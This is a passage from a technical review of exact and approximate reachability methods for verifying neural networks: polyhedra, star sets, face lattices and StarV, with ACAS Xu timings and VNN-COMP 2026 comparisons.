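| Mixing, 250 neurons | 72.7 | 51.2 | 45.1 | 1.6 |
| Lazy with partition, 141 neurons | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.3 |
| Lazy with partition, 250 neurons | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.4 |

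Only the exact scheme on the network with 250 neurons comes close to matching the claim. For the smaller network, going from two cores to four reduces the running time by only 7%.

For ACAS Xu, Tran and colleagues plot the time for property 3 on N2_9 against the number of cores, measured on a larger machine. The axes run from 0 to 30 cores and from 800 to 2,200 seconds, so the longest time shown is at most 2.75 times the shortest. If the curve runs from one core to about 30, linear scaling would have cut the time by a factor of about 30, or by more than 7 if it starts at four cores. The speedup falls short of linear partly because the machine's 32 listed processors are 16 physical cores that each run two threads.

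The paper gives one cause of poor scaling, the time MATLAB needs to start its parallel workers. This explains why the lazy scheme with a partition became slower on more cores. Start-up time is too short to explain the exact scheme's results, because those lazy runs took at most 0.8 seconds including start-up, while the exact runs took minutes.

Two other possible causes lie in the algorithm itself. The first layer keeps only one core busy, and the next layers may not receive enough polyhedra to occupy the rest. The program also finishes each layer before it starts the next, so if one polyhedron splits many times, the other cores run out of work and wait.

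Later measurements fit the first of these explanations. For the star-set paper, Tran and colleagues reran the polyhedron method for property 4 on a cloud machine with 90 cores. Compared with the four-core desktop, the time fell from 3,283 seconds to 770 on N3_8, from 523 to 275 on N5_7, and only from 249 to 233 on N2_9. The machines differ, so the ratios don't measure scaling exactly, but networks with more polyhedra sped up more. N2_9 ends with 16 polyhedra, and the number never falls from one layer to the next, so at least 74 of the 90 cores were idle at any time.

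The same layer-by-layer loop can scale well when there are enough sets. On network N2_8, the star-set version took 790 seconds on one core and 80 on ten, and produced a final reachable set of 421 stars. The 2019 paper does not report how many polyhedra the digit networks produced, so the weak speed-up on the network with 141 neurons could be due to too few polyhedra or to a few that took much longer than the rest.

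## From polyhedra to star sets, 2019 to 2026

In October 2019, five months after the polyhedron paper, the same seven authors replaced polyhedra with star sets. The new exact method keeps stepReLU and the layer-by-layer loop but stores each piece as a star set. It was 36 to 80 times faster on the cases that both methods finished.

### Why polyhedra were slow

Cutting a polyhedron is easier with a list of inequalities, but applying a weight matrix and flattening are easier with a list of vertices. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, blame the slow running times on constant switching between the two lists.

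For a single neuron, the program may have to cut a polyhedron, convert the lower half to vertices, flatten it, and convert it back to inequalities before making the cut for the next neuron. Both conversions are computationally hard, and the program may repeat them for every piece in every layer.

### Star sets

A star set ⟨c, V, P⟩ consists of a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are the basis vectors v₁ to vₘ, and a predicate P, which is a list of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d. It represents the points

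x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, for all α with Cα ≤ d.

The inequalities restrict the weights α, not the point x itself. This makes both basic operations cheap:

- The affine map Wx + b gives the star ⟨Wc + b, WV, P⟩. Only c and V change.
- A cut by the half-space Hx ≤ g leaves c and V alone and adds the inequality (HV)α ≤ g − Hc to P.

Flattening is also an affine map, which sets one entry of c and one row of V to zero. The inequalities on α stay the same. If the set were stored as an ordinary list of inequalities, the program would have to eliminate a variable.

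The |x| network from the first section shows how stepReLU works on a star. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and the two hidden neurons hold (x, −x) before ReLU. As a star, this segment has centre (0, 0), one basis vector (1, −1), and the condition −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The stepReLU for neuron 1 cuts it at α = 0 and flattens the lower half. The stepReLU for neuron 2 then flattens the other piece:

| Stage | Basis vector | Condition |
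|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | (1, −1) | −1 ≤ α ≤ 1 |
| After neuron 1, upper half | (1, −1) | 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 |
| After neuron 1, lower half | (0, −1) | −1 ≤ α ≤ 0 |
| After neuron 2, first arm | (1, 0) | 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 |
| After neuron 2, second arm | (0, −1) | −1 ≤ α ≤ 0 |

The last two rows are the arms of the L. (The published algorithm may also store the corner as a separate star, because it computes the neurons' ranges before the first cut.)

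Stars do not reduce the worst case of 2^N pieces for N neurons. Each cut also adds to the list of inequalities, and finding the exact range of a neuron still takes two linear programs. But in the exact method the number of weights in a star never grows, so a set that starts with five inputs needs at most five weights, however wide the layers are.

### Recovering every violating input

The weights α identify the same input at every layer, so an output star also records which inputs produced it. In the |x| network, the input is α itself, and the two output stars are y = α and y = −α. Suppose outputs of 0.8 or more are unsafe. Adding α ≥ 0.8 to the first star and −α ≥ 0.8 to the second gives all the inputs that produce unsafe outputs, from 0.8 to 1 and from −1 to −0.8.

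The general procedure is the same. The program adds the unsafe region's inequalities to the predicate of each output star and discards any star that becomes empty. It then combines each remaining predicate with the centre and basis vectors of the original input star to form a new star. The union of these new stars is the complete set of violating inputs.

Tran and colleagues demonstrated this on ACAS Xu network N2_8 with an artificial property that the network violates. Of the 421 stars in the reachable set, 60 entered the unsafe region, and converting those 60 into input sets took just under a second. They point out that random simulation can often find one bad input quickly. The complete set of bad inputs also shows a developer whether the failures fill a large or tiny region, and it can supply examples for retraining.

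### A tighter approximation than the box

The star paper also replaces the lazy scheme. Where a neuron's input x ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the lazy scheme keeps only the output range from 0 to u. The approximate star method introduces a new variable y for the neuron's output and adds three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For each neuron whose input may change sign, three inequalities describe the smallest triangle that contains the graph of ReLU between the input's bounds l and u. The set never splits, so each layer produces a single star. Each of these neurons adds one variable and these three inequalities to the star, which makes the linear programs in later layers slower to solve.

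The gain over the box comes from keeping y tied to x. In the |x| network, the third inequality gives y₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 for the first neuron and y₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2 for the second. Their sum is at most 1, which is the true maximum, whereas the box allows 2. The approximation also does better on the running example of the May paper:

| Method | Range of y₁ | Range of y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy scheme | [0, 2.5] | [0, 5] |
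| Approximate star | [0, 0.75] | [0.5, 5] |
| Exact | [0, 0.5] | [1, 5] |

For the first output, one approximate star is as tight as the lazy scheme with 64 input boxes.

The star paper's pseudocode has a wrong constant in the third inequality, although the formula in the text is correct. Taken literally, the pseudocode would return an empty set for the |x| network, and an empty set passes every safety check.

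### The comparison of October 2019

Tran and colleagues tested the methods on 17 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, all of them safe. Polyhedra and exact stars each ran on 90 cores of the same cloud machine. Eleven of the cases test property 4 in the numbering of Katz and colleagues. (The star paper calls it property 3, and the May paper calls it property 1.)

The polyhedron method reached its one-hour limit in seven cases: one of these eleven and all six from the other properties. Five of the eleven show the pattern, with times in seconds:

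| Network | Reluplex | Polyhedra | Exact stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2_2 | 451 | over 3,600 | 43.7 |
| N2_3 | 293 | 2,759 | 37.2 |
| N2_8 | 653 | 1,153 | 31.0 |
| N3_7 | 357 | 1,116 | 14.0 |
| N5_7 | 42 | 275 | 7.7 |

In the ten cases that the polyhedron method finished, it took about 50 times as long as the exact star method on average. It was also slower than Reluplex in all ten, although Reluplex used no parallel computing.

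The comparison between stars and polyhedra is fair because both ran on the same hardware with the same number of cores. The comparison with Reluplex is less fair because exact stars used 90 cores to run about 19 times faster on average. On N2_8, the only network for which the paper gives a single-core time, stars took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653, so the advantage of stars on that network came from parallel computing.

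Approximate stars ran on one core and proved 14 of the 17 cases, usually in about six seconds. Tran and colleagues also reimplemented two rival approximations in NNV. One, which encloses the graph of ReLU in a parallelogram, proved five cases. The other, which uses a triangle with only one lower inequality, proved six.

In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested properties 3 and 4 on all 45 networks with four cores. They left out the group's earlier polyhedron method because it timed out on most of the networks. The exact star method finished on every network, taking a total of 1,371 seconds for property 3 and 470 for property 4. This version was faster partly because it estimated many neuron ranges from the ranges of the weights α, which avoids some of the linear programs.

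### Face lattices

Yang and colleagues found another way to avoid the conversions. They still keep a polytope's vertices, but also store its face lattice, which lists the faces of every dimension (corners, edges, polygons and so on) and records which faces contain which others.

A tetrahedron, for example, has four corners, six edges and four triangles. A plane that separates one corner from the other three crosses three edges and three triangles. The cut creates a new corner on each crossed edge, a new edge across each crossed triangle, and a new triangle through the solid. If a crossed edge belongs to a crossed triangle, the new corner on that edge is an endpoint of the new edge across that triangle. The program can therefore update the whole structure without converting anything. It determines whether the plane cuts the polytope by checking which side each corner lies on, which requires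 no linear program.

For each piece, the program also stores the matrix and vector that map its part of the input region to the current layer. The program cuts the input region, so the polytopes have no more dimensions than the input, and it can recover the inputs that violate a property. For network N1_2 and property 2, these inputs form a union of 104 polytopes.

Yang and colleagues compared the tools on all 45 networks, with a five-hour limit per network. The table gives total times in seconds. ReluVal is Wang and colleagues' symbolic-interval tool.

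| Tool | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 17 timeouts | 2 timeouts | 28,454 | 11,880 |
| ReluVal | 467 | 28,019 | 759 | 56 |
| Exact stars | 31 timeouts | 31 timeouts | 7,457 | 1,157 |
| Face lattices | 31,312 | 255 | 511 | 296 |

Properties 1 and 2 have much larger input regions, and the exact star method failed on most networks for these properties, while the face lattice method finished on all of them. The 255 seconds for property 2 probably cover only the safety check, because the two properties share their reachable sets and the program could reuse those it had computed for property 1. ReluVal was far faster on property 1 because it does not compute the exact output.

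The advantage of face lattices over stars on properties 3 and 4 is smaller than the table suggests. In the NNV paper, stars took 1,371 and 470 seconds on the same model of processor. Face lattices are 2.7 and 1.6 times faster than that, rather than 15 and 4 times. Yang and colleagues probably tested an earlier version of the star code.

Face lattices suit networks with few inputs, even if the networks have many neurons. On a network with three inputs and 3,057 neurons, the face-lattice method computed 462,833 output sets in about five and a half hours, while the exact star method did not finish in ten hours. But the lattice grows quickly with the number of inputs. A box in d dimensions has 3^d faces, counting the box itself. That is 243 faces in five dimensions and about 7 × 10²³ in 50.

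### Probabilities and larger networks

In 2025, *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presented a Python tool that extends stars in two ways. First, it can calculate the probability of a violation when the inputs follow a normal distribution cut off at the edges of the input region. Each unsafe output star corresponds to a set of inputs, and the tool adds up the probabilities of these sets.

For property 2 on network N1_6, the exact analysis produced 376,352 output sets, of which 80,621 were unsafe. It took 1,287 seconds on 16 cores and gave a violation probability of about 9 in a million. A faster version, which discards sets with a probability below 1 in 100,000, took 228 seconds but only narrowed the violation probability to between about 4 in a million and 5%.

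The exact figure is doubtful, however. A check with ten million random samples found four violations, an estimated probability of 0.4 in a million. If the computed probability were right, there should have been about 90, and chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. Small numerical errors in 80,621 separate probabilities might explain it.

The output sets are still informative where violations are common. For property 3 on N1_7, all 500 were unsafe, so the network violates the property on the entire input region, which a verifier that stops at the first bad input cannot show.

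StarV's second extension saves memory on image networks by compressing matrices that are mostly zeros. Tran and colleagues verified VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while up to 3,000 pixels of one image varied. This took a little over two hours on a local computer, and none of the other tools they tried finished that case. However, each pixel could change by only a thousandth of a brightness level on the usual 0 to 255 scale, so the result is better evidence of scale than of useful robustness.

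NNV has also expanded to other kinds of network over the three versions listed in VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary*. The first, in 2020, covered feed-forward and image networks as well as control systems. Version 2.0, in 2023, added recurrent networks and standard file formats. Version 3.0, in 2026, adds video and graph networks, fairness checks, and analysis of errors in a network's weights. It also offers a statistical method for networks too large for a full analysis, but its guarantees hold only with a chosen probability.

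### ACAS Xu in 2026

ACAS Xu is now a routine test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all 186. NNV solved 177, finding all 47 violations but proving only 130 of the 139 safe cases.

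The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds the output from above and below with linear functions instead of computing a reachable set. It adjusts the functions' slopes to tighten the bounds. If the bounds are still too loose to settle the property, it splits the problem into cases, for example by fixing a neuron as on or off, and bounds each case again. It therefore splits only where the property remains undecided, whereas exact stepReLU splits a set whenever a neuron's input changes sign within it. Computing the bounds takes mostly matrix operations, which run well on graphics processors. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now documents the tool for users of MATLAB, the software for which NNV was written.

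In the competition, NNV generally looked for a violation by simulation first, then tried increasingly tight approximate stars, and computed exact sets only if those failed. It came fifth overall, and its Python successor, n2v, came eighth. The description of n2v lists stars, zonotopes and boxes as its set representations, but not polyhedra.

Stars remain competitive on these small networks. The star-based tool nnenum, which combines exact and approximate analysis, proved all 139 safe cases without a graphics processor. It found 44 of the 47 violations and received a penalty for one answer. Vibecheck, which came second overall, also uses star sets as one of its techniques. The gap is much wider on the full set of benchmarks, which includes large image networks. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 cases, NNV 1,991 and nnenum 1,378.

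*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) compared output bounds on the large input region of property 1, without splitting it into cases. NNV's approximate stars gave output ranges about 11% narrower than those of α-CROWN, the bounding method inside α,β-CROWN. NNV took 5.9 seconds per network on average, and α-CROWN took 3.1 on a graphics processor. The competition results therefore probably depend more on how the tools split and search than on the quality of a single approximation.

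The bounds from NNV and α-CROWN were still much looser than the tightest available. Khalife and colleagues used quadratic inequalities that also relate neurons to each other, and their ranges were 3.4 to 4 times narrower. Each bound took about 258 seconds, so the ten bounds for a network with five outputs need about 43 minutes of solver time, plus the time to prepare bounds for the hidden layers. When Khalife and colleagues passed these hidden-layer bounds to α-CROWN, its output ranges shrank by about a third.
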